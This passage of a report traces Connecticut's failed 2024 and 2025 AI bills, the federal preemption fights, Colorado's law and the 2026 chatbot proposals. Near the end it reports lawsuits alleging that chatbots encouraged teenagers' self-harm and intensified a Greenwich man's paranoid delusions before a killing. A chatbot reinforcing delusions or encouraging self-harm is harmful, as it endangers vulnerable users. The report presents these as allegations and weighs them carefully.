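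CBIA supported the bill's training programs but criticized its rules for companies. After the Senate vote, CBIA reported that businesses and economic development leaders had proposed a compromise in which the rules would take effect only once a "critical mass" of surrounding states had adopted similar ones. The Senate's bill had no such clause. The clause would have addressed the fear of going first, but it might also have delayed the rules for years, since CBIA wrote that no other state in the Northeast was close to proposing similar rules.

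### Lamont's veto threat

After the Senate vote, Ritter seemed more willing to let the House take up the bill. He praised Maroney as "a tremendous legislator" and said of the House, "We're stuck between him and the governor." He suggested he might call the bill for a vote unless the administration openly threatened a veto, which it had so far only hinted at. "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill,'" he said.

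CT Mirror judged that Lamont generally hated to make veto threats and that Ritter could have spared him one by not calling the bill for a vote. Lamont's office declined to comment on the Senate vote and stood by its statement from two days earlier, which did not mention a veto.

According to CBIA, the Connecticut Post reported on Tuesday, May 7, that Lamont would veto the bill if it reached him. Maroney said the same day that the bill would not advance, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024). Ritter never called it for a vote, and the session ended at midnight on Wednesday.

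Lazzaro quotes the reasons Lamont gave the news site CT Insider. He was not convinced that "50 states each doing their own thing" made sense, or that Connecticut should act first. If the federal government would not lead, he thought states should act "as a collective", and he said he had suggested working with the other governors. He also worried that burdensome rules would send AI startups to Georgia or Texas. He thought the issues were complicated, and that lawmakers were trying to push the bill through in days after two weeks of heavy rewriting. He preferred a smaller pending bill against deceptive election media and deepfake pornography.

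Lamont's reasons closely resembled those of the trade groups, and Lazzaro thought industry opposition had "seemingly" affected support for the bill. Lazzaro may be right, but the quoted remarks do not show that lobbyists changed Lamont's mind. Lamont had been a cable television entrepreneur before entering politics, and his economic development department had opposed the bill.

Reporters also gave different reasons for the bill's death. Bloomberg Government blamed a "standoff" between Ritter and Lamont, while Newsday (2024) wrote that the veto threat "scuttled the bill". Newsday's account fits the order of events better, because Ritter had said a veto threat would stop him from calling the bill, and Lamont then made one. Time was also short. On the last night, Ritter said of the session in general that "there are just some bills you can't do because of time".

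Lamont wanted states to act together, which was closer to Maroney's approach than the dispute suggests. Maroney had spent a year working on AI bills with legislators from Colorado, Texas, Alaska, Georgia and Virginia, including both states that Lamont expected to attract Connecticut's startups. Consumer Reports' *Connecticut’s landmark Artificial Intelligence bill clears the Senate* noted that several states had introduced bills based on Connecticut's. But individual legislators could not commit their states, and Lamont wanted governors to agree. Only Colorado passed a near-identical bill that month.

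The argument about startups was harder to settle because no state had yet applied rules like these to private companies. Lamont named no company that planned to leave, and Wallace spoke for only one that welcomed the rules.

Maroney said it was disappointing that Connecticut was "losing its chance to lead" and promised to return the next year with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition", according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*. A month later, he compared the effort to his privacy law, which had also taken more than one year, and predicted in Pluribus News' *Conn. senator plans to reintroduce AI regulation bill in '25* (2024) that "with more work" the AI bill would pass in 2025. A bill extending paid sick leave had followed a similar path, falling just short in 2023 and passing in 2024. Ritter said it had helped that lawmakers knew by then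 what could pass.

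## The 2025 bill: a late rewrite and a second failure

Maroney brought his AI bill back in January 2025, again as SB 2, and started with less Republican support. The General Law Committee had approved the 2024 bill 22–0, but it approved the 2025 bill 17–4 on March 21, with Paul Cicarella of North Haven, the committee's senior Republican senator, voting no, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's tally. Two months later, Cicarella helped pass the bill in the Senate after Maroney removed the rules on discrimination.

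### How it differed from the 2024 bill

The 2025 bill still centered on a duty to use reasonable care to guard against foreseeable discrimination, and it still required documents from developers and impact assessments by deployers. But it was milder than the 2024 bill in most respects.

| | 2024 bill, as the Senate passed it | 2025 bill, as the committee approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial factor in a decision | Could alter the outcome | Alters the outcome |
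| Deployers exempt from impact assessments | Those with fewer than 50 employees that did not train the system on their own data | Those of any size whose developer took over the work by contract, on certain conditions |
| Guaranteed chance to fix violations | Five months | One year |
| Main duties begin | February 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |

The bill added duties for *integrators*, companies that build someone else's high-risk system into their own product. For example, a payroll company that bought a program for ranking job applicants and sold it as part of its hiring software would have been an integrator. It would have needed a binding contract with the program's developer that settled which of them would give customers the required documents. Integrators would also have had to use reasonable care and publish a statement on how they managed the risk of discrimination.

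The new definitions narrowed the bill. The legislative committee's text limited algorithmic discrimination to unlawful treatment. It also excluded AI output that a person had helped to produce, if that person had meaningfully considered the data and could change the result. Companies could have avoided the rules by adding a human reviewer, and the attorney general would then have had to argue about how meaningful the review was.

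The bill would have required companies to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers. An employer whose software discriminated against 300 applicants would not have had to report it. The bill also treated insurers as compliant if they followed the state insurance commissioner's AI rules, and banks if their regulators applied equally strict rules.

The bill went further than the version the Senate passed in 2024 in one respect, because it restored duties on developers of general-purpose models. These duties were lighter than the ones Maroney had dropped the year before. Developers would have had to give deployers the information needed for an impact assessment, but would not have needed a copyright policy or a public summary of their training data.

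### The governor's rival bill

Lamont had a bill of his own, SB 1249. According to the Connecticut General Assembly (2025), it would have:

- had the state's chief data officer publish government data useful for building AI
- had the economic development department plan a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could test products for a limited time under relaxed rules
- created a fund for Connecticut companies working on AI or quantum technology, run by Connecticut Innovations, the state's venture capital arm

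Lamont's bill also stated that using AI is no defense to a claim of discrimination. A landlord who turned away tenants because of their race could not have escaped liability by blaming the screening software. This fit Lamont's view that existing law was enough. But unlike SB 2, the bill would not have made the landlord check the software for bias.

CBIA, the business lobby, backed the governor's bill, SB 1249, in *AI Legislation Targets Innovation Economy*. When SB 1249 and SB 2 left committee, CBIA also supported "the disclosure requirements contained in the proposed legislation", according to its *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills*. CBIA probably meant the disclosure rules in SB 2, since SB 1249 was mainly about investment and data.

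The two bills overlapped, because SB 2 also had a sandbox. *Dueling Approaches Shape Connecticut's AI Policy* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, described the real division as whether Connecticut should lead on regulation or wait for more agreement among states.

The governor could stop Maroney's bill, SB 2, more easily than he could pass his own, SB 1249. The General Law Committee approved both bills on the same day, but neither chamber voted on SB 1249. Its official history, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists no co-sponsors.

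The Judiciary Committee then approved SB 2 on May 6. John Kissel, the Republican who had called the 2024 bill the work of a "nanny state", said he would stay opposed until Lamont and legislators reached "a meeting of the minds", according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025). Melissa Osborne, a Democratic representative, voted for it as "a work in progress".

### May 14: the morning offer

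Maroney rewrote the bill twice on May 14, the day of the Senate vote. That morning he announced a version that would protect companies from punitive damages if they worked to prevent discrimination, instead of requiring them to do so, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. Courts can award punitive damages to punish a defendant, in addition to compensating the victim.

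An amendment that Maroney filed but the Senate never adopted sets out how this would have worked. If someone sued a company for algorithmic discrimination under the state's unfair trade practices law, the court could not have awarded punitive damages against a deployer that met two conditions. First, the discrimination must not have resulted from willful, wanton or grossly negligent conduct. Second, the deployer must have either fully complied with a recognized standard, such as the federal AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001, or carried out a risk program and yearly impact assessments much like those in the committee's bill.

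The conditions for developers were stricter. Under the draft, a developer that followed a recognized standard would still have had to give deployers the material for an impact assessment and publish a statement about its high-risk systems. Victims could still have won compensation, and the attorney general's powers would not have changed.

The bill was already much weaker. It no longer imposed a duty of reasonable care or covered integrators. A company that ignored the standards would have broken no new rule and would only have risked higher damages if someone sued it and won.

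Pluribus News reported that even this version "proved politically fraught", without explaining why. One possible reason is that it kept a definition of algorithmic discrimination in state law and was written on the assumption that people could sue over it. Cicarella wanted to limit lawsuits against developers and users of AI, and a company's lawyer might have thought the draft would encourage them.

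### The evening deal and the vote

At about 9:30 that night Maroney reached a deal with Senate Republicans, and debate began an hour later, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill*. He agreed to remove the two sections on algorithmic discrimination. The final text was a strike-all amendment, which replaced the whole bill. Republican senators Cicarella, Kissel, Heather Somers and Jason Perillo co-sponsored the amendment.

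The Senate passed the bill 32–4 shortly before midnight. All 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans voted for it, CT Mirror reported. The four opponents were Republicans Tony Hwang of Fairfield, Eric Berthel of Watertown, Ryan Fazio of Greenwich and Rob Sampson of Wolcott.

Maroney had decided that a strong bipartisan vote mattered most because he hoped it would get the bill through the House. After the 2024 failure, he had promised to return with a "bigger coalition". Speaking to Pluribus News the day after the vote about the parts of the bill he had given up, he said, "I'm disappointed I didn't do the work necessary to build a bigger coalition."

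The deal won over Republican senators, but Governor Lamont was not part of it. Maroney told reporters that Lamont's office had earlier seemed agreeable to transparency rules, but "that was before there were words on paper", Government Technology reported. Maroney had given up his main provisions without a promise that Lamont would sign the rest.

### What the Senate removed and what it kept

The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis lists the changes from the committee's bill. The Senate removed:

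- the duty of reasonable care and the definition of algorithmic discrimination
- all duties on developers and integrators of high-risk systems
- deployers' risk programs, impact assessments and public statements
- the rules for general-purpose models and for marking AI-generated content
- several state projects, including a technology advisory board and a shared computing cluster

The remaining requirements for companies were mostly the 2024 bill's disclosure rules. Companies would have had to disclose that a chatbot was AI, notify people before using a high-risk system for a consequential decision about them, and explain unfavorable decisions, including the type and source of the data used. The bill also kept people's rights to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where "technically feasible".

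Under the Senate's version, people could appeal a decision only if it rested on incorrect personal data. The committee's bill had the same limit, but it also let people examine the data about them. The Senate dropped that right, so a person would have had to work out from a general description whether the company had made a mistake.

Under the Senate's version, the car loan applicant whose credit file listed a debt she had already repaid could still have corrected the file and appealed. If her file was accurate but the model scored her lower because of her ZIP code, she would have had no right to appeal, and the bill would not have required the lender to check whether its model treated mostly Black neighborhoods worse. The explanation she received might have mentioned location data, which could have given a lawyer somewhere to start.

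The rewrite also exempted federal contractors, health care providers, health plans and the companies that handle data for those providers and plans. The list of consequential decisions no longer included health care or insurance. The bill therefore no longer addressed the automated refusals of medical claims that Senator Saud Anwar had cited in 2024. Around the same time, the Senate also removed rules on insurers' use of AI from a separate health insurance bill, according to MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025).

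For other companies, the adopted text would have broadened coverage but made the duties much lighter. The version published by the Connecticut General Assembly returned to the 2024 test of whether the AI's output was "capable of altering the outcome" and dropped the exclusion for output that a person had helped to produce. It also had no special treatment for banks and no guaranteed period for fixing violations.

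CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) complained that the amendment removed every exemption except the one for health care. Federal contractors were also exempt, but the complaint had merit because a five-employee landlord using AI to screen tenants would have had to follow the same notice and appeal rules as a national bank.

The attorney general alone would have enforced the disclosure rules, and individuals could not have sued under them. The bill would also have required the attorney general to run an education program for small businesses. Legislative staff estimated that carrying out the whole bill could cost $3 million or more in the next budget year.

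Several additions were about using or studying AI. The bill would have commissioned a plan for an AI safety institute, required each state agency to study whether generative AI could improve its work, and introduced AI lessons in some elementary and middle schools. Employers giving notice of mass layoffs would have had to disclose whether AI was a cause. The rewrite also replaced the committee's sandbox with a plan for one, as in Lamont's bill.

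### The governor's case for waiting

Lamont mainly objected to "a patchwork quilt of regulations", with Connecticut's "probably stricter and broader than most". He feared that 30 other states would try to lure away Connecticut's programmers. He also thought the state's consumer protection laws were already strong enough to punish illegal conduct, whether or not it involved AI.

These arguments fit the committee's bill better than the one the Senate passed. By midnight the bill no longer regulated how developers built or tested their systems. A company could have met most of its duties with standard notices, though handling corrections and appeals would have taken staff time. The argument about existing law was also weaker against notice requirements, because people who don't know that software helped reject them are less likely to use the rights they already have.

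Daniel O'Keefe, Lamont's chief innovation officer and economic development commissioner, called regulation "too early" and said a state with 1% of the country's population should not be among the first few to act, according to CT Mirror. He thought companies would take the bill to mean that they could not take risks in Connecticut because the state did not yet understand AI. A small state does have less power to make companies adapt, since they can avoid its market without losing much business. But Connecticut was no larger in 2022, when it passed its privacy law without waiting for Congress.

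Speaker Ritter had presented himself in 2024 as stuck between Maroney and Governor Lamont, but in 2025 he tended to agree with Lamont. The morning after the Senate vote, he said that Connecticut was too small and that "when other states or Congress does it, it will be easier". He also questioned whether Connecticut should be the first state to regulate "in this way".

Colorado had passed its broader law in 2024, and Utah had passed a law the same year that required some licensed professionals to disclose their use of AI, so Connecticut would not have been first. Lamont's own worry, about being first in the region, was more accurate. Virginia's legislature had passed a bill with similar goals, but its governor had vetoed it.

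House Minority Leader Vincent Candelora, a Republican, argued that one state cannot regulate AI, citing California's and Colorado's laws, which he said "aren't getting off the ground" (Craven, 2025, *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*). Senate leaders Looney and Duff replied that Congress was unlikely to act. Republicans in Congress were proposing to ban state AI rules for ten years.

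CBIA objected to the cost of the final bill, especially the cost of having people review adverse decisions. Those reviews would have been a real expense for an employer that rejects hundreds of applicants, but only applicants whose data was wrong could have appealed. CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025) also raised a broader concern about how "any substantive regulation of AI use" might affect investment, which Maroney could not have addressed by trimming the bill.

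Hwang made a similar case in Connecticut Senate Republicans' *Senator Tony Hwang Votes Against SB 2* (2025), stressing his agreement with the governor. He said the bill would open "new pathways for lawsuits", although its text ruled out private suits. He also criticized it for not fully addressing racial and cultural bias. The committee's version had done more about bias, but it would have put more of the burdens he objected to on companies.

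### Winfield's objection

Gary Winfield voted for the bill but criticized it the most sharply. He told the Senate that it had "a glaring hole" and that the discrimination provisions had been important to him and other members of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus. "Broken lives and broken people are often the cost of business," he said. Maroney apologized to him on the floor.

The evidence Maroney cited supported Winfield. A University of Washington study had found that AI tools for screening résumés strongly favored white-sounding and male names, a bias that a notice would not have revealed to an applicant. The Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) said that at least 80% of companies used AI in employment decisions and at least half of large landlords used it to screen tenants.

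Winfield also said that the revised bill protected businesses from the consequences of discrimination, according to Government Technology, but that was an overstatement. The protection from punitive damages was in the morning's draft, and Maroney removed it along with the rest of those sections. Discrimination law still applied in full, but Black and brown residents lost the requirement that companies look for bias before anyone complained.

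### Why the House never voted

For a day the compromise seemed to be working. "It's constructive, so we're going to take a look at it," Lamont said on May 15, in a video quoted by Pluribus News. Ritter and House Majority Leader Jason Rojas met Lamont's chief of staff that morning, and Ritter offered to help "bridge the divide". He told Craven that if the Senate had reached a deal with the administration, "we'd love to run the bill."

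No such deal followed. The bill reached the House calendar on May 16, and the Connecticut General Assembly's official history ends there. CT Mirror reported that Lamont again threatened a veto and Ritter again declined to call the bill for a vote. In the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), Maroney's office also blamed the veto threat for the bill's failure.

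Lack of time explains less of the bill's failure in 2025 than in 2024. The House had 19 days to take up the 2025 bill, compared with 13 the year before, and the new text was simpler. Republicans' threats to filibuster made the last days difficult for every bill, but Ritter could have brought this one to the floor earlier.

The Senate's 32 votes were enough to override a veto, but House Democrats had only one vote to spare. Candelora gave little sign that Republicans would help. He pointed out that "two ends of the Republican spectrum", the conservative Sampson and the moderate Hwang, had both voted no.

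Support among House Democrats may also have weakened. The official history lists 22 House members as co-sponsors, compared with at least 47 in 2024. Co-sponsorship is only a rough measure of support, because legislators sign on to bills for many reasons. But the rewrite had removed the provisions that mattered most to some of the bill's supporters, so they had less reason to fight a governor and a speaker of their own party.

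### What passed by other routes

Some of the bill's less disputed parts became law anyway, mostly through the state budget. According to CT Mirror, the budget bill made it a crime, starting October 1, 2025, to share "synthetically created" intimate images of a person without consent. That wording doesn't mention AI, so it could cover fakes made by other means. The budget also provided $500,000 for the online AI academy and $100,000 for AI training at Boys and Girls Clubs, including one in Maroney's home city of Milford.

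Lamont had supported a law against intimate deepfakes since 2024, and he favored AI training. Neither put new duties on companies that used AI to make decisions. A separate bill on AI in the workplace, SB 1484, would have done so by requiring employers to disclose when they used AI to help assess workers. It passed the Judiciary Committee but went no further.

SB 1295, an update to the state's privacy law, did place new duties on companies. The House passed it 127–15 at 12:16 a.m. on June 4, the last day of the session, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Vote for SB-1295 Roll Call Number 339* (2025). Companies that collect sensitive data must tell consumers if they use personal data to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People can also refuse to let automated systems use their data for significant decisions about housing, insurance, health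 care, education, criminal justice and employment.

SB 1295 also lets people question a decision an automated system has made about them, which is close to what SB 2 would have required. If the decision is about housing, they can correct inaccurate data and have the company reconsider. SB 2 would have extended the right to correct data to decisions about jobs and loans.

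## What changed between June 2025 and January 2026

Governor Lamont's objections to the failed bills depended partly on what Congress and other states did. In the seven months after the 2025 bill died, Congress declined to ban state AI laws but passed no general AI law. President Trump ordered federal officials to fight state laws, and other states went ahead with rules for chatbots and for the most powerful AI models. Families also sued AI companies over deaths they blamed on chatbots.

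### The failed federal moratorium

Trump's tax and spending bill of 2025 at first contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Under the US Senate's version, states that regulated AI would only have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, so Connecticut could have passed Maroney's bill and gone without the money.

Even this version divided Republicans. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee argued that it would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. She and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had introduced the moratorium, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that critics said states could still lose the exemption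 for any rule that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

Maroney had attacked the proposal five days earlier. In Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump's Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025), he said it would stop states from protecting children online, fighting deepfake pornography and upholding their privacy laws. After the vote, he still defended the idea behind the discrimination rules he had cut from his own bill six weeks earlier. He compared state AI laws to "a neighborhood watch for computer programs" that kept AI from treating people unfairly over jobs and loans, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats.

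The vote also weakened one argument for waiting. While the moratorium was pending, a legislator could reasonably object that Congress might soon block any law Connecticut passed on AI. In May, Senator John Kissel had cited the Trump administration's support for AI as a reason not to regulate it yet, CT Mirror reported.

### What Trump's executive order could do

Republicans in Congress tried again in early December but failed to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025.

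An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. Congress can override a state law by passing a federal one, and federal agencies can sometimes do so through regulations. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that a president generally cannot do so alone, and this order did not claim to. Every state AI law was still in force the next day. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to keep complying.

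What the order could do was make state laws more costly to pass and defend. Its text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave federal officials several tasks:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money.
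- Other agencies had to consider giving certain grants only to states that did not pass such laws, or that agreed not to enforce them while they received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Two of the president's advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would do the same more broadly.

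Bullock thought the planned lawsuits were weak. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws because it regulates interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork even though they affected farmers in other states. Bullock read that decision as generally allowing state laws unless they deliberately favor a state's own businesses. A law that burdened outside AI developers and exempted Connecticut's would probably fail, but Maroney's bills made no such distinction.

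Bullock considered the threat to funding more serious. An estimated $21 billion or more in broadband money was at risk nationwide, about half of the program. Small conservative states with large rural populations need that money most. Connecticut is also small, but like other wealthy Democratic states, it can more easily do without the money.

Under the order, the advisers' draft bill could not override otherwise lawful state laws that protect children. Bullock pointed out that this exception did not apply to the lawsuits or the grant conditions. Sacks gave a broader assurance about children's safety, saying "We're not pushing back on that," according to Connecticut Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025). The only state law the order criticized by name was Colorado's, on the ground that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models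 to produce false results.

A bill about children and chatbots therefore carried less federal risk than one like the 2024 bill. In *White House Moves to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025), the business lobby CBIA noted the order's exception for minors. Maroney gave no sign that the exception had shaped his plans. He told Pluribus News (*States push back on Trump AI executive order*) that he was preparing a bill on transparency and chatbots and that the order "doesn't change my plans."

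### How Connecticut's leaders responded

Connecticut officials cited the order more widely than any other outside event. Bob Duff, the Senate majority leader, said "Executive orders are not law" in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney, Looney & Duff Oppose Trump Executive Order* (2025). Martin Looney, the Senate's president, said the state would press ahead with broad regulation, according to *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* (Bedayn, 2025).

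Maroney also looked for allies elsewhere. The day after Trump signed the order, Maroney said he had met that day with "a couple dozen state legislators" who all planned to proceed, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump order against US state AI laws leaves opening for pushback*. Later that month, Maroney, Duff and two other Connecticut legislators joined legislative leaders from 25 states in signing a letter condemning the order, according to Eng (2025) in *CT state legislators sign multistate letter condemning Trump order on artificial intelligence*.

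Chris Davis of CBIA took the opposite side, arguing that a national framework would let Connecticut businesses "compete on a level playing field." Lamont had made much the same argument until then, so his response mattered most.

In a January interview for Hartford Business Journal's *Lamont proposes bill to protect kids from AI 'chatbots'*, Lamont said he still preferred national standards and did not want Connecticut to act alone, but he thought states should be free to act. He said it made little sense for the federal government to step aside and also block states from dealing with AI's risks. If Washington stalled, he wanted a regional approach, and he said Connecticut was talking to Massachusetts and California.

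Most of this repeated his position from 2024. The clearer change was that he now said the state should "start with the kids" in protecting people from the harms of AI and social media. His own 2026 bill included safety rules for companion chatbots.

Maroney and his allies kept citing federal inaction through the 2026 session. Maroney told CT Mirror that "based on past precedent, there will not be a national standard," and Looney told a CBIA audience in March that states had to fill the vacuum. When the Senate passed SB 5 in April, Maroney said, "We can no longer wait for DC to act," according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026). But both men had made much the same argument in 2024, and it failed to persuade Lamont. Another year without a federal law strengthened the argument, but it was probably not enough on its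 own.

### Colorado's law, from signing to repeal

Colorado had passed a law nearly identical to Connecticut's 2024 bill just as that bill failed. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators could not agree on changes in the regular 2025 session. In a special session later that year, several competing bills failed, and legislators only postponed the law to June 30, 2026.

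Polis set up a working group in October 2025. The group released a proposal in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon recount in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

By then, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit against the old law, and a federal court had halted enforcement in April, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) nonetheless reported in mid-June that the White House had given no indication that it would challenge a state AI law in court to enforce the order. The Associated Press may not have counted the Justice Department's joining a suit against a law that Colorado had since replaced.

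Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The 2024 law never took effect, and the new one starts on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care that developers and deployers would have owed, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It also drops the required risk programs and yearly impact assessments.

The new law still covers many kinds of consequential decisions. Employers must tell people when they use covered software, CFO Dive reported. If the software "materially influence[s]" a decision that goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to describe its role. An applicant in Colorado will learn that a program helped reject her, but the law will no longer require the employer to check whether the program rejects women more often.

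This is close to the bill that Connecticut's Senate passed in May 2025, after Maroney removed the same duties. Colorado reached a similar compromise a year later.

### What Colorado showed about the broad approach

Critics could treat Colorado as a warning. Its governor doubted the law from the start, its legislature spent two years trying to fix it, and CT Mirror reported in January 2026 that putting it into effect would cost more than expected. The reporter called Colorado a "test case" and concluded that other states would need precise definitions and clear review procedures before trying anything similar. The clearest example of a Connecticut leader using Colorado as a warning came earlier, in May 2025, when House Republican leader Vincent Candelora cited its troubles.

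Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, so no one learned whether it would have driven companies away or caught hidden bias. Lamont's prediction that programmers would leave for other states also remained untested. But Colorado did show that passing a law before the governor and industry accept its main duties can move the fight to the next session. Connecticut would have faced the same risk if Ritter had called a vote on the 2024 bill and Lamont had reluctantly signed it.

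Colorado's repeal came too late to explain why Connecticut narrowed its approach. Maroney gave up the duty of care in May 2025, a year before Colorado did, and Connecticut's House passed SB 5 about two weeks before Polis signed Colorado's replacement law. Only Colorado's earlier delays could have influenced Connecticut, which also had its own reasons. Davis complained in January that impact assessments implied that "every business is discriminating unless they can somehow prove that they're not." CBIA had been making similar objections since 2024.

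Colorado's law was also weak evidence in 2025 that a state could act. Colorado had already passed it, but Lamont threatened a veto anyway. A law whose start date kept moving did little to reassure a governor who worried about being an outlier. Colorado's replacement law is better evidence, since it shows that a state can agree on notices and explanations even after dropping a duty to prevent discrimination, but it came too late to help SB 5 pass.

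### Chatbot and frontier laws in other states

Narrower laws in other states did more to address Lamont's worry about going first. By December 2025, Colorado, California, Utah and Texas had laws that set some AI rules across the private sector, according to Bedayn. States were also regulating companion chatbots and frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose systems), both of which Maroney's earlier bills had barely covered.

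California's 2025 law on frontier AI models requires their developers to write and publish safety protocols. Bullock considered this a light burden because all the frontier developers already did so. The leaked draft of Trump's order attacked the law by name, but the final version did not mention it.

New York's RAISE Act, still pending in mid-December, became law by the end of the year. Both laws aim to prevent catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack or a large-scale hack, according to the Associated Press. They apply to a handful of large AI companies, not to every employer that buys hiring software.

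New York and California also acted early on companion chatbots. Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Iowa followed, and Connecticut became the seventh state with such a law, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. In California, however, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought its broad prohibitions would in effect ban children from using chatbots.

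New York's laws mattered in particular because New York borders Connecticut. In 2024 CBIA had pointed out that no other northeastern state was close to adopting rules like Maroney's. By January 2026 that was no longer true for chatbots and frontier models, and Connecticut would be following New York and California if it regulated them. Lamont does not seem to have mentioned New York's laws in his January interview.

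Maroney cited other states as models. When he and Attorney General William Tong previewed their 2026 proposals on February 5, he said legislators would consider a Connecticut version of California's Delete Act, which lets people request the deletion of their personal data. CT Mirror, which reported his remarks, described the proposals in SB 5 and its companion privacy bill as inspired by laws elsewhere.

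Other legislatures were changing their approach in a similar way. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 despite Trump's order, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. Many had given up on broad bills that governors had vetoed or blocked, and introduced more targeted ones instead.

### Deaths and lawsuits linked to chatbots

The best-known cases involved teenagers. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that the company had cut short its safety testing, according to Fox News. In an earlier case, a Florida mother sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide.

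In one Connecticut case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their Greenwich home in August 2025, according to police. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 11, the day Trump signed his order. The suit alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

That same week, Tong joined a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general who wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), the letter listed the Greenwich deaths, the suicides of the two boys, and the deaths of a 35-year-old in Florida and a 76-year-old in New Jersey. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026,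 to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Minors' Data Protection Drives Connecticut Privacy Enforcement* (2026) reported that Tong was also investigating how chatbots protected minors.

The lawsuits contain allegations, and a death after long conversations with a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot caused it. Most of the people on Tong's list were adults. The Greenwich case is a reason to make chatbots respond better to delusions, but age limits would not have helped. Tong and Maroney acknowledged in February that adults with mental health needs might need more protection too.

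Officials also relied on figures about how many teenagers used companion chatbots. Maroney cited research that put the share at 75%. Hartford Business Journal reported that 72% of teenagers in a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media had used an AI companion at least once. These figures show how many teenagers could be exposed to harm, but not how many were harmed, because trying a chatbot once is very different from depending on it. A CT Insider investigation found that Connecticut students were forming relationships with AI companions and that many popular apps had few age safeguards.

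Harm from chatbots is the outside development most clearly tied to what Connecticut's decision-makers did next. Maroney said in February that when the state passed its privacy law in 2022, "we hadn't envisioned what chatbots would mean" or how many children would use them as companions. Governor Lamont's bill cited reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm, and the General Law Committee's report on SB 5 referred to "documented incidents" of the same kind (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). In February, Lamont said of the proposed limits on chatbots, "I agree with all the restrictions" (CT Mirror).

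Chatbot rules also avoided much of Lamont's old objection. They would fall mainly on national technology companies, while the 2024 bill would have put duties on Connecticut lenders, landlords and employers. Existing discrimination law, which he had considered sufficient for hiring and lending, did not address a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself. But these differences don't explain why Lamont would accept new rules for hiring software, which Maroney still wanted to pass in the same session.

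## How separate proposals became one bill in the 2026 session

When the 2026 session opened on February 4, Governor Lamont already favored limits on companion chatbots, but he had shown no interest in new rules for hiring software. Eleven weeks later, the Senate voted on a single bill that covered both and included several of his proposals.

### Four bills in one committee

The subjects started out in four bills, all of which went to the General Law Committee:

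- SB 5, on online safety and AI, covered companion chatbots, hiring software, frontier developers and AI training for residents.
- SB 4, on data privacy, covered data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, and would have let people have brokers delete their data.
- SB 86, from Lamont, covered companion chatbots, a regulatory sandbox and the release of state data.
- HB 5037, also from Lamont, covered minors on social media.

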